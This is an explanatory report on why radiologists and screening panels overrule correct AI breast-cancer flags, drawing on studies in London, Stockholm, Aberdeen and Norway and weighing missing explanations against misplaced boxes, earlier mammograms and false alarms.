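# Why doctors overrule accurate AI cancer-screening results, and whether missing explanations are the reason

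## How a screening result becomes a decision, and what the AI shows

Breast cancer screening uses regular X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers in women who have no symptoms, while the cancers are still easier to treat. England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

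Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now read these images about as well as specialists do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built by Google, run on the mammograms of 115,973 women, flagged more of the cancers than the first human reader had, but raised slightly more false alarms. Yet in several studies, doctors reviewed an AI system's flag on a woman who did have cancer and decided against further tests. A common hypothesis is that doctors hold back because the AI gives no reasons, but there are competing hypotheses. Most of the evidence on this question comes from breast screening and may not apply to other cancers, where the images, the follow-up tests and the number of doctors involved can differ.

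### From mammogram to biopsy

A standard examination has four images, two of each breast from different angles. A reader (a radiologist or other trained professional who interprets screening images) looks at them, usually alongside the woman's earlier mammograms. Each reading took about 25 seconds in an older British measurement that Kelly and colleagues relied on. The reader then records a normal result or recommends recall, which means calling the woman back for further tests.

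In England, a second reader reads the same images. Under the NHS guidance for image reading, *Breast screening*, last updated in March 2024, this double reading is mandatory and every reader is expected to report at least 5,000 cases a year. If both readers see nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result and is invited again three years later. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel looks again and decides whether to recall her. Swedish studies call this step consensus discussion. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to reduce unnecessary recalls.

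Arbitrators see only cases that a reader has flagged or that raised another concern, such as a symptom. They can dismiss false alarms, but they cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed. Researchers have tested AI systems as the second reader, and in that arrangement arbitration is where doctors see the AI's result and can overrule it.

Women who are recalled go to an assessment clinic. The NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, updated in January 2026, prescribes further imaging, usually with ultrasound, then a clinical examination and, where the findings call for it, a needle biopsy to give a pathologist tissue to examine. Under the guidance, readers should document both the suspicious feature and its location so that the clinic team knows what to look for. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, and the wait makes many of them anxious. NHS England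 (2025) counted 68,664 women referred for further checks in 2023-24, of whom 16,677, about one in four, had cancer.

The United States mostly uses single reading. One radiologist interprets the mammogram and assigns it a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, and no panel reviews the decision. If the radiologist uses AI, the same person forms the first impression, looks at the AI's output and resolves any conflict between the two. American radiologists also recall many more women. *National performance benchmarks for modern screening digital mammography* reports a national recall rate of 11.6% of screens, compared with 4.0% in the five English services that Kelly and colleagues studied. Findings about English panels may therefore not apply to American radiologists.

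### Counting right and wrong

Take 10,000 women, of whom 60 have breast cancer. Suppose the readers recall 1,160 women, and further tests confirm cancer in 52 of them. The other 8 women with cancer get a normal result. Three measures describe how the readers did:

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall: 52 / 60, or 87%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers leave alone. There are 9,940 such women, and the readers recall 1,108 of them needlessly, so specificity is 8,832 / 9,940, or 89%.
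- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer: 52 / 1,160, or 4.5%.

These numbers are close to the American benchmarks of 86.9% sensitivity, 88.9% specificity and 4.4% PPV. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures* gives separate PPVs for two later steps, one for women whom a radiologist advises to have a biopsy and another for women who have one. PPV here always refers to recall.

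In this example, a specificity of 89% produces 21 false alarms for every cancer found because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. The same arithmetic applies to AI. In the evaluation by Kelly and colleagues, the Google system flagged 65 of every 1,000 women, and about 9 of those 65 had a cancer that came to light within 39 months, so roughly six flags in seven were false. Even when a system is very good, a doctor will usually be right to doubt a flag.

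On the day of screening, nobody knows about the 8 women whose cancers the readers missed. Suppose 5 of them notice a lump or another symptom and get a diagnosis before their next screening appointment. Their cancers are called interval cancers. The other 3 have no symptoms, and readers find their cancers, called next-round cancers, at the next scheduled screen.

Neither term implies that someone made a mistake, because a cancer can also grow, or first become visible, after the screen. The NHS guidance on interval cancers, also titled *Breast screening* and updated in November 2024, estimates that about 3 in every 1,000 screened women develop one. In about 80% of these cases, the earlier mammogram shows no cancer. Another 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% show a cancer that most readers would have caught.

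All of these measures depend on the reference standard, which is the evidence used to determine who had cancer. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted interval and next-round cancers as well as those found at the screen itself. The AI's sensitivity was 54% by that standard, and the first reader's was 44%. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the AI's sensitivity was 91%. The long follow-up is the fairer test of whether an AI can find cancers earlier than people do, but it can also count an AI flag as correct because a cancer surfaced three years later, even if there was little or nothing for the doctors to see on the original mammogram.

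### What the AI computes

An image-reading AI is a neural network, a program with very many adjustable numerical settings. Developers give it many images with known outcomes and adjust the settings until its outputs fit those outcomes. The Google system's training images came from 76,142 women in the UK and the US. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system processes a new examination. One network uses all four images to make a prediction for the whole examination. Another searches each image for suspicious areas and draws a box, or region of interest, around each area. A third combines the outputs of the first two and gives every box a score.

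The system gives each woman the highest of her box scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and flags her when max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) is above a cut-off *t*, called the operating point. Doctors see the boxes that scored above the cut-off but no numbers, so they can't tell a box that barely cleared it from one that cleared it by a wide margin.

Part of the reason the AI flags a particular woman is the cut-off, or operating point, that people chose, and a good choice for one set of images can be a poor one for another. Kelly and colleagues ran the system at two London services without affecting anyone's care. At one of them, it flagged 11.3% of examinations in the opening weeks, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. The team had set the cut-off using images from years earlier. After they adjusted it, the AI flagged 6.7% in the remaining weeks.

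Other products display more. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) include an example screen with a suspicion score for each outlined area. Services can also use AI without showing doctors this kind of second opinion, for instance to sort examinations by risk and decide how many people should read each one.

### Why a result is not a reason

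A colleague, by contrast, might write "new spiculated mass, absent in 2022" on the form. Spiculated means that thin spikes radiate from the edge of the mass, a typical sign of cancer. This short note names the kind of finding, the feature that makes it suspicious and the change since an earlier image. Another reader can check each part separately and disagree with one of them ("that was there in 2022, the angle was different").

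A yes or no gives the doctor nothing to check in this way. A score shows the degree of suspicion and a box shows where to look, but the doctor still has to work out what the suspicious thing is supposed to be. A note from the Google system could not have included "absent in 2022" anyway, because the system does not analyse earlier mammograms. Kelly and colleagues point out that the NHS's screening software also required a reason for every recall, but the AI did not supply one.

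Human readers work fast, and some of what they pass on to arbitrators is a mark on a diagram, which is not so different from a box drawn by the AI. But a panel can often ask a colleague what the mark means.

An explanation, in the sense that matters for these studies, is anything shown beyond the bare result that is meant to tell the doctor why the AI reached it. The candidates differ a good deal:

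- A heat map colours the image according to how strongly each part influenced the AI's output. It can show that the AI responded to the upper left of the breast without showing whether it responded to a mass, to specks of calcium or to a fold of skin.
- A box marks an area that the system has picked out as suspicious. It is cleaner than a heat map and easier to compare with a biopsy site, but it too gives only a location. Whether it counts as an explanation or as part of the result is debatable.
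- A confidence value is a number for how suspicious the AI's output is. Doctors can read it as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that of the women who score 10%, about 10% have cancer. Kelly and colleagues found that their system's scores fell short of this.
- Similar past cases are earlier images with known outcomes that the system treats as close to the present one. The doctor then has to judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant.
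- Written reasoning names findings in words, as a colleague would. It is the only one of the five that can state a reason outright. It can also be fluent and wrong, or describe real features that had no part in producing the score.

Written reasoning was also the least developed of these in practice. Schiaffino and colleagues found no clinical applications of large language models in breast imaging as of August 2025.

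### The right patient and the right place

An AI is accurate about the patient if it flags a woman who has cancer, and accurate about the location if its box is on the cancer. Most headline figures measure accuracy about the patient.

The AI is most likely to flag the right woman but mark the wrong spot when the cancer is hardest to see. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers. Among those flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases and the precise lesion in 58%. Warren and colleagues, using data from two of the same services, put the AI's sensitivity for interval cancers at 27% counting by patient and 16% counting by lesion.

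The test for whether the AI had marked the right place was also lenient. Both teams compared the AI's box with one that specialists had drawn around the known cancer, and divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. A result above 0.1 passed, although a radiologist checked the weak matches by eye. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.1 when only about 18% of each overlaps the other.

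Some of the flags that were right about the patient were probably luck. The AI flagged 5.7% of women who stayed free of cancer. If 80 of every 100 interval cancers left no trace on the earlier mammogram, that false-alarm rate alone would put a flag on four or five of those 80 women. (The AI may, of course, pick up traces that human reviewers cannot see, in which case the share of luck is smaller.)

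Counting results by patient can make doctors look wrong when they judged the AI's mark correctly. A panel might study a box the AI drew, find normal tissue inside it and send the woman home, and a year later she has a cancer somewhere else in that breast. A count by patient records this as a correct AI result that the doctors wrongly overruled, even though the panel was right about the box. An accurate explanation of why the AI drew it there would only have given them more reason to dismiss it.

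### Is missing reasoning the cause?

Some of the people who built and tested these systems suspect that doctors overrule correct results because the AI gives no reasons. After London panels overruled 93 correct AI recalls, Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, called for more explainable results and work on building experts' trust. Warren and colleagues raise the same possibility more tentatively.

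Doctors may overrule a correct AI flag for at least three reasons other than a missing explanation. They may have compared the image with an earlier one and seen no change. The AI may have marked the wrong place. Or there may have been so many false alarms before that doctors had reasonably learned to discount the next flag. If missing explanations are the cause, adding them while keeping the AI's answers and boxes the same should lead doctors to accept more of the correct flags. If the cause is misplaced boxes or false alarms, explanations might change little, and developers would do better to improve the boxes or move the operating point.

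The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Greater acceptance alone would not achieve this, because doctors who follow the AI more often when it is right may also follow it more often when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Agreement between doctor and AI is not a substitute for appropriate reliance either, since both can be mistaken.

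Ordinary hospital records are unlikely to show why doctors overrule AI results. Screening readers in England must enter a reason when they recall a woman, but Schiaffino and colleagues advise that radiologists need not explain in their report why they overruled an AI finding. Researchers generally have to ask the doctor, run an experiment, or infer the reason from what was on the screen.

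## The London study: panels that overruled correct AI recalls

Warren and colleagues found the 93 overruled cancers by rerunning past screening rounds. They used the mammograms of 50,000 women from two NHS centres in London, mostly from 2016, replaced the second reader with the Google system, and asked working NHS readers to arbitrate wherever the centre's rules required it. Because the images were years old, the researchers already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, and the readers' decisions did not affect anyone's care.

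The team registered the plan in mid-2022 with ISRCTN, a public register of clinical studies, as *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research paid for the work. Google built the system, trained the readers to use it and employs several of the authors.

### Two versions of the same screening round

The AI could not process 4,354 of the examinations, for example because the woman had breast implants or the set did not contain exactly four images. The researchers dropped another 44 women whose records were incomplete or contradictory. That left 45,602 women, of whom 723 had cancer. Screening had found 352 of these cancers at the time; another 136 were interval cancers and 235 were next-round cancers.

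The researchers included each woman's case in both a human arm and an AI arm. In the human arm, they used her two original readers' decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. They then applied each centre's arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers marked for recall went straight to the clinic. Centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader marked for recall.

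These rules produced 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The AI arm may have had more partly because human second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision, as Kelly and colleagues report, while the AI worked from the images alone.

The 22 arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers, with 13.5 years of experience on average. Only one had used AI before. Google gave them a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision alongside the correct answer. They then worked in pairs through the study cases, in batches of ten, at their usual workstations but outside working hours.

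For each case, the pair first looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous round. In the human arm, they then saw what both original readers had written or drawn, which research radiographers had copied by hand to keep the final outcome hidden. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes together. The boxes had no scores or labels giving the type of abnormality.

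The pair agreed on a suspicion score for each breast and drew a box around anything they wanted to recall. They also recorded whether the earlier mammogram had changed their decision and, in the AI arm, how satisfied they were with the AI's assessment. Unlike researchers in Aberdeen, Warren and colleagues did not collect a reason each time the pair overruled the AI.

### How the AI's advantage disappeared

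In the table, a cancer counts as flagged if at least one of the two readers in that arm wanted to recall the woman, and as recalled if she would still have gone to the clinic after arbitration. Warren and colleagues published the percentages, and the counts were calculated from them.

| | Cancers | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
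| Found at the screen | 352 | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| Interval | 136 | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| All | 723 | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

The human arm's 100% in the first row is true by definition, since screening could only have found a cancer that somebody flagged. In the next two rows, before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the interval and next-round cancers and the human arm 51, a lead of 73 cancers that doctors might have caught up to three years earlier. After arbitration, the lead was ten, including nine at centre 1.

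The AI arm comfortably met the study's main requirement, that its sensitivity and specificity be no more than five percentage points below the human arm's. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The AI also cut reading time by an estimated 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, even with the extra arbitrations, but it did not find cancers earlier.

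In the companion paper, Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the AI as second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7%, but they counted cancers that reached arbitration. When people actually arbitrated the cases, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the human arm (the first row of the table), where no AI was involved, the pairs saw both original readers' opinions and dismissed 26 cancers that the original screening had caught. This gives a rough idea of how often panels differ for no special reason, and some of the 93 overruled AI flags are probably ordinary disagreements of the same kind.

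### Panels overruled human readers too

Of the 93 cancers that the AI flagged and the pairs dismissed, 13 had been found by screening at the time, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The AI had put at least one box on about 332 of the cancers found at the screen, and the pairs overruled it on 13 of them, or roughly 4%. It had done the same for about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs overruled it on 80 of them, or roughly three in four.

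The boxes looked the same in both groups and came with equally little explanation. So an unexplained flag was not enough, by itself, to make doctors refuse a recall. (In most of the first group, the human first reader had wanted a recall as well, which must have helped.)

The pairs also dismissed most human flags on the later cancers, though a somewhat smaller share than of the AI's flags. In the human arm, they dismissed 30 of 51 (59%). In the AI arm, 124 later cancers had a flag and the AI flagged 105 of them, which implies that the first human reader alone flagged the other 19. The pairs dismissed 13 of those 19 (68%), compared with 76% of the AI's.

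Nineteen is a small number, and the comparison is biased against the human readers. When a human flag convinced the original panel and the clinic confirmed a cancer, that cancer counted as found at the screen. The human flags left among the later cancers had therefore already failed to lead to a diagnosis. If stronger human flags were included, the gap between human and AI might be wider. Still, a colleague's written opinion, often with a diagram, did not persuade the panel to recall most of these cases, and it is hard to see why a comparable note from an AI would have persuaded it to recall nearly all of them.

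### Wrong location

Specialists who had not taken part in the arbitration were able to mark where 84 of the 93 cancers were, or where they later appeared.

| Where the AI's boxes were | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In the remaining 36 of the 84 cases (43%), the box shown to the pair contained no known cancer. Warren and colleagues consider this enough to explain the overruling, and it is the best supported of the explanations they consider. A recall might still have helped some of these women, because the clinic would have taken further images and might have found the real cancer, but the box gave the pair no good reason to order one.

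That leaves 48 women for whom at least one box was on a cancer. For interval and next-round cancers, this means the box was on the part of the earlier mammogram where the cancer later appeared. A specialist who has seen the later images can mark that spot even if it looked normal at the time. Most interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. The share with no visible sign is presumably lower among those the AI located, but it is unlikely to be zero.

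The team had anticipated the problem, and its 2022 ISRCTN registration lists a check on whether the AI's boxes on interval cancers matched real radiological evidence in the original image. The specialists also graded how visible each lesion was, from very subtle to obvious. But the published breakdown of the 93 sorts them by location, not visibility, so it does not show which cancers a pair could have seen and which nobody could.

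### Earlier mammograms

Readers judge a suspicious area partly by whether it has changed. An area that looked the same three years ago is usually harmless, although a slow-growing cancer can look stable too. The readers knew that the AI could not compare current images with earlier ones.

Of the 93 overruled cancers, 75.3% came with an earlier mammogram, compared with 50.5% of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. Where there was one, the pairs said that it had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases and in 60.0% of all cases. (These are the figures in the paper's results section. Its discussion section gives 48.4% instead of 50.5%, and 71% instead of 65.7%.)

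The pairs said that an earlier image had changed their minds in about 46 of the 93 cases. This is the closest thing in the study to a reason from the doctors themselves, and it is unrelated to whether the AI explained its result.

The comparison with other cases is weaker than it looks, though. The gap between 65.7% and 60.0% is small, so earlier images influenced the pairs about as often when they wrongly dismissed a cancer as in the rest of their work. The gap between 75.3% and 50.5% is larger, but most women in the comparison group were healthy, and they may have differed from the 93 in age or in how often the database held an earlier image. And 75% is not high for a screening population, since 86% of screens in the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied were repeat screens. A better comparison would be with the AI-flagged cancers that the pairs did recall.

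Kelly and colleagues' results provide some indirect support. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, the AI recalled 7.1% and the first human reader recalled 11.8%, and the AI found slightly more cancers. Among women who had come before, the AI still found more cancers than the human readers but also recalled more women. Compared with the human readers, the AI raised more false alarms in the group whose earlier images only the humans could see.

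The 46 cases in which an earlier mammogram changed the decision could include all, some or none of the 24 women whose only boxes were on the cancer. If they include most of these women, missing explanations could account for very little of the overruling.

### Too many boxes

The 93 overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 boxes each in places where there was no cancer, compared with 0.52 for all 723 cancers. Warren and colleagues suggest that these extra boxes may have distracted the readers or made the AI look unreliable.

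Part of this difference comes from the counting method. The 0.52 is an average over all cancers, including the roughly 40% on which the AI drew no boxes. Without them, the average is about 0.9 per flagged cancer, much closer to 1.27. A misplaced box also counts as an extra box, so the 36 women with no box on their cancer automatically raise the average for the 93. The "too many boxes" and "wrong location" explanations therefore partly overlap.

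Incorrect boxes could have distracted the pairs from a correct one only in the 20 cases where one box was on the cancer and others were not. The pairs might have recalled some of these women if they had seen only the correct box. But they also dismissed 24 women whose only box was the correct one, so removing the incorrect boxes would not reliably have been enough.

The pairs may also have overruled correct recalls because they resembled false alarms, though the study could not test this. Among healthy women, 7% had at least one box, and those women averaged about 1.7 boxes. A pair looking at one of the 93 cancers therefore saw a case much like a false alarm, and most of the cases the AI sent them were false alarms.

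### Missing reasons

After discussing earlier images and box locations, Warren and colleagues add that the problem may be "more fundamental" and that readers could not see why the AI was recommending a recall. This is conjecture, which they signal with "perhaps". Every pair in the AI arm saw the same kind of display, so the study cannot compare cases with explanations to cases without them.

The human arm can't substitute for that group. It included something like reasons, in the second reader's notes, but it also differed in who had flagged the woman, which women had been flagged and how often the flags were right. The notes also weren't always informative, since for 954 women the paperwork gave the human reader's opinion without any location.

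The satisfaction ratings don't show why the pairs overruled the AI, because people who have just rejected a result will naturally say they are dissatisfied with it, whatever their reason. The pairs were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases (about 81), compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Those 81 must include at least 12 of the 24 women whose only boxes were on the cancer, so the pairs were often dissatisfied even when the AI's result was correct and uncluttered.

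The survey at the end of the study, which comes closer to the readers' own views, found lukewarm trust in the AI's information. Of the 21 readers who answered, one did not trust it at all, 15 trusted it somewhat (the second-lowest of five options), four moderately and one very much. Nobody chose "extremely".

Asked in an open question where the AI was unreliable, 12 readers wrote that it flagged too many calcifications, specks of calcium that are often harmless. Twelve mentioned cases with earlier images, and six of the readers mentioned both. These are complaints about the AI's judgement and about the information it lacked. The readers also supported a list of improvements that included naming the type of abnormality, showing a confidence value for each box and making the output more explainable, so some of them evidently wanted reasons. But doctors may want features that would not change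 their decisions, and the survey questions were about the AI in general, not the 93 cases.

The location data limit how far missing explanations could account for the overruled recalls. An explanation could properly have led to a recall only if the AI had placed a box on a cancer, which it did for at most 48 of the 84 women. The explanation would also have needed something visible to point to. Explanations could even have made some readers more likely to overrule the AI. A reader who already believes that the AI flags calcifications too often might dismiss a box labelled "calcification" faster than one with no label.

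The cases are too few to be sure, but an explanation probably had the clearest chance to help with the 24 women whose only boxes were on the cancer. A simple follow-up would show those cases, mixed with a realistic number of false alarms, to new pairs of readers and give half the pairs an accurate description of the finding.

### How often overruling was right

The AI flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the panels correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. Warren and colleagues report this as 73.8%, but that is not quite the panels' success rate, because some of the 3,124 never came before a panel. At centre 1, women whom both the first reader and the AI marked for recall went straight to the clinic.

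The pairs overruled the AI 2,400 times. They were right in 2,307 of those cases (96.1%) and wrong in 93, so they spared about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismissed.

Most of the AI's flags were false, which makes the 96% figure less impressive. The AI flagged about 437 women with cancer and 3,124 without, so someone who overruled it at random would have been right 88% of the time. The pairs did clearly better, since 4% of the flagged women they dismissed had cancer, compared with about 30% of those who were recalled.

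If the pairs had deferred to the AI in all 2,400 cases, the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from 3.9% to about 9.2%. Of every 100 additional women recalled, about four would have had a cancer within 39 months, and the AI's box would have been in the right place for only about two. That yield is close to the American PPV, although the American figure is based on a shorter follow-up. Whether the extra recalls would be worthwhile depends on how much one values an earlier diagnosis against the anxiety and extra tests, and on how many of these cancers the clinic could have confirmed at that stage.

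A useful explanation would have to help doctors pick out the 93 from the 2,307, and so far nothing in the London data indicates which features of a case would let them do that. Warren and colleagues mention other options, such as a stricter cut-off or sending women straight to recall when the AI is very confident.

### From conjecture to headline

Public accounts of the study have been less careful than the paper. In Google's announcement, *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, Matias and Shetty (2026) wrote that specialists "occasionally overruled" the AI when it had detected cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But for interval and next-round cancers, the pairs overruled about three of every four correct flags. O'Hare, announcing the results for Imperial College London, reported that the AI did about as well as people at arbitration but did not mention the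 93 cancers.

A Sky News report republished as Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (2026) did include them, but said the researchers often put the overruling down to "confusion about the AI's approach", which they had only raised as a possibility. The report also took the increase in arbitrations as a sign that doctors found the AI harder to trust. But the centres' rules determined which cases went to arbitration, using a human decision from years earlier and the AI's output, so the increase did not reflect doctors' trust in the AI.

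### Live panels

The 22 readers knew that no patient would be affected, and nearly all of them were new to AI. They might have accepted more of the AI's recalls if they could have missed a real patient's cancer, or fewer if they had already seen it raise false alarms for a year.

The EDITH trial will study panels whose decisions affect women's care. It is to include 660,000 women at about 30 British centres, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to use two human readers, AI in place of the second reader, or AI to determine how many people should read each mammogram. People make the final decision in all three groups. Recruitment has begun in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (November 2026).

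The researchers plan to study how readers behave with different AI products and different cut-offs. Each centre receives one product, also assigned at random, so the researchers may find out whether panels accept more correct flags from some products than from others. But the products will differ in accuracy as well as in what they display, and none of the trial's three groups isolates the effect of an explanation.

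## Stockholm and Aberdeen: mammograms flagged only by AI

In Stockholm and Aberdeen, an AI system read the same mammograms as the human readers. While the women were still waiting for their results, a panel in each city reviewed the AI-only flags, the examinations that the AI marked as suspicious and the human readers did not. The panels recalled fewer than one in twenty of the women with AI-only flags, and about one in five of those recalled had cancer.

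Neither figure includes the number of cancers among the flags that the panels turned down, so the two figures don't establish that the panels should have accepted more flags. Some people think they do, and see distrust in them, because a fifth of the accepted flags were cancers.

### Who flagged the mammogram in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial, ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system from the South Korean company Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023). If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman.

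These panels had more information than the London pairs. They saw the AI's score for the whole examination, an outline around each suspicious area and a separate score for each outline. All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists took part, including the trial's lead author, and their median experience was 17 years. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs.

In the trial's main result, one radiologist plus the AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and to slightly fewer recalls. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) sorted 5,489 flagged examinations, from among 54,991 women, by the source of the flag to see how the panels had treated each group. The last column below divides their cancer counts by their flag counts.

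| Flagged by | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

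(The recalls add up to 1,353, five more than the total in the paper.)

The panels recalled women about three times as often after a flag by one radiologist as after an AI-only flag, yet the AI-only flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses (19 versus 9). Those numbers are small, and chance could plausibly explain the difference. The panels also recalled fewer women flagged by the AI and one radiologist than women flagged by two radiologists, even though the first group had nearly seven times as many cancers per flag, a difference that chance could not explain.

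The panels did take the AI into account, though. When one radiologist had flagged a woman, they recalled her 14.2% of the time if the AI had passed her as normal and 38.6% of the time if the AI had flagged her too. When both radiologists had flagged her, the recall rate was 57.2% without the AI's flag and 82.6% with it. Part of this difference would have occurred even if nobody had looked at the AI's output, because the AI tends to flag the images that look most suspicious. But a second radiologist's agreement was associated with a much larger increase, from 14.2% to 57.2%, even though on these figures it was a weaker sign of cancer than the AI's agreement.

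If the panels gave the AI too little weight, the clearest harm shown in the table is unnecessary recalls. The panels recalled 623 women whom radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and 605 of them turned out not to have cancer. Dismissing all such flags would have spared those 605 women further tests but missed 18 cancers. The table does not show how many cancers were missed because the panels dismissed the AI's flags.

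### What the Aberdeen panels wrote down

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, which evaluated 10,889 women in the NHS between February and October 2023. Readers and arbitrators worked as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers looked at the mammogram again. These readers saw the AI's recommendation and up to three areas outlined in yellow. Their instructions were to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, not only those with plainly suspicious findings.

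The results from Mia, an AI product from the British company Kheiron, differed from the decisions for 1,345 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women (4.1%), and 11 had cancer. Seven of the cancers were invasive and four were confined to the milk ducts. Routine screening had found 106 cancers in the same group, so the extra review raised the number of cancers found by about a tenth.

"AI-only" has a slightly looser meaning here than in Stockholm, because some of the 1,345 women, including those with four of the 11 cancers, had already been to arbitration. In those four cases, a human reader's suspicion had been dismissed, but senior readers later recalled the woman after seeing the AI's outlines. The second look and the lower threshold may have mattered as much as the AI did, but these recalls are hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors always refuse to believe it.

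The Aberdeen team also recorded why the senior readers decided against recall in the other 1,290 cases. The numbers of women below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reason for not recalling | Share | Women (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| No notable change since the earlier mammogram | 53.6% | 691 |
| Benign features in the marked area | 30.2% | 390 |
| Vascular calcification (calcium in a blood vessel) | 7.0% | 90 |
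| Scar or other change from earlier breast surgery | 2.6% | 34 |
| No lesion seen | 2.4% | 31 |
| Earlier tests of the same area had found no cancer | 1.6% | 21 |

In more than half of these cases, the readers relied on a comparison with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Adding the cases where they relied on surgical history or earlier test results brings the total to about 58%. A fuller explanation of the AI's reasoning would not have answered the objection that an area looked the same three years earlier, because answering it required the earlier images.

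Benign features and vascular calcification account for another 37%. In these cases the readers saw something in the marked area but disagreed with the AI about what it was. A written reason might have helped the readers notice an irregular edge they had overlooked, or confirmed that the AI had flagged calcium in an artery.

The lack of an explanation probably mattered most directly in the roughly 31 cases (2.4% of the dismissals) where the readers saw no lesion, because they could not tell what the AI had responded to.

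The recorded reasons may not fully explain why readers dismissed a flag. A reader who distrusts the software is unlikely to write that on a form, and someone already inclined to dismiss a flag may be quick to settle for "no change". However, a Norwegian review offers some evidence that earlier images do alter how radiologists judge AI-flagged mammograms.

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, selected 120 mammograms that two AI systems had both placed in their top 5% of risk scores. One of the systems was a slightly later version of the Lunit product used in Stockholm. Both original radiologists had read these mammograms as normal, and the women had remained free of cancer for up to six years. Two radiologists reviewed the areas that the AI had marked. They rated 56 of 60 examinations (93.3%) as entirely normal when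 earlier images were available, but only 35 of the other 60 (58.3%) when they were not. They rated most of the remaining 25 "probably benign".

The reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer, which must have made them readier to call findings normal in both groups, but this does not explain the difference between the groups. The most common reason in Aberdeen, "no change", therefore looks like a real influence on readers' judgement. Because the review contained no cancers, it could not show how often that reason is mistaken. In London, an earlier mammogram had changed the decision in about half of the 93 overruled cancers.

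The Norwegian review also helps explain the second and third rows of the Aberdeen table. About 70% of the AI marks on these cancer-free mammograms were on calcifications alone, compared with 25% of the cancers in a parallel sample of high-scoring mammograms. Spiculated masses made up 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms.

### Quick reviews

A member of the Aberdeen team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

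| Review time | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63.0%) | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 (26.5%) | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 (8.5%) | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 (1.2%) | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
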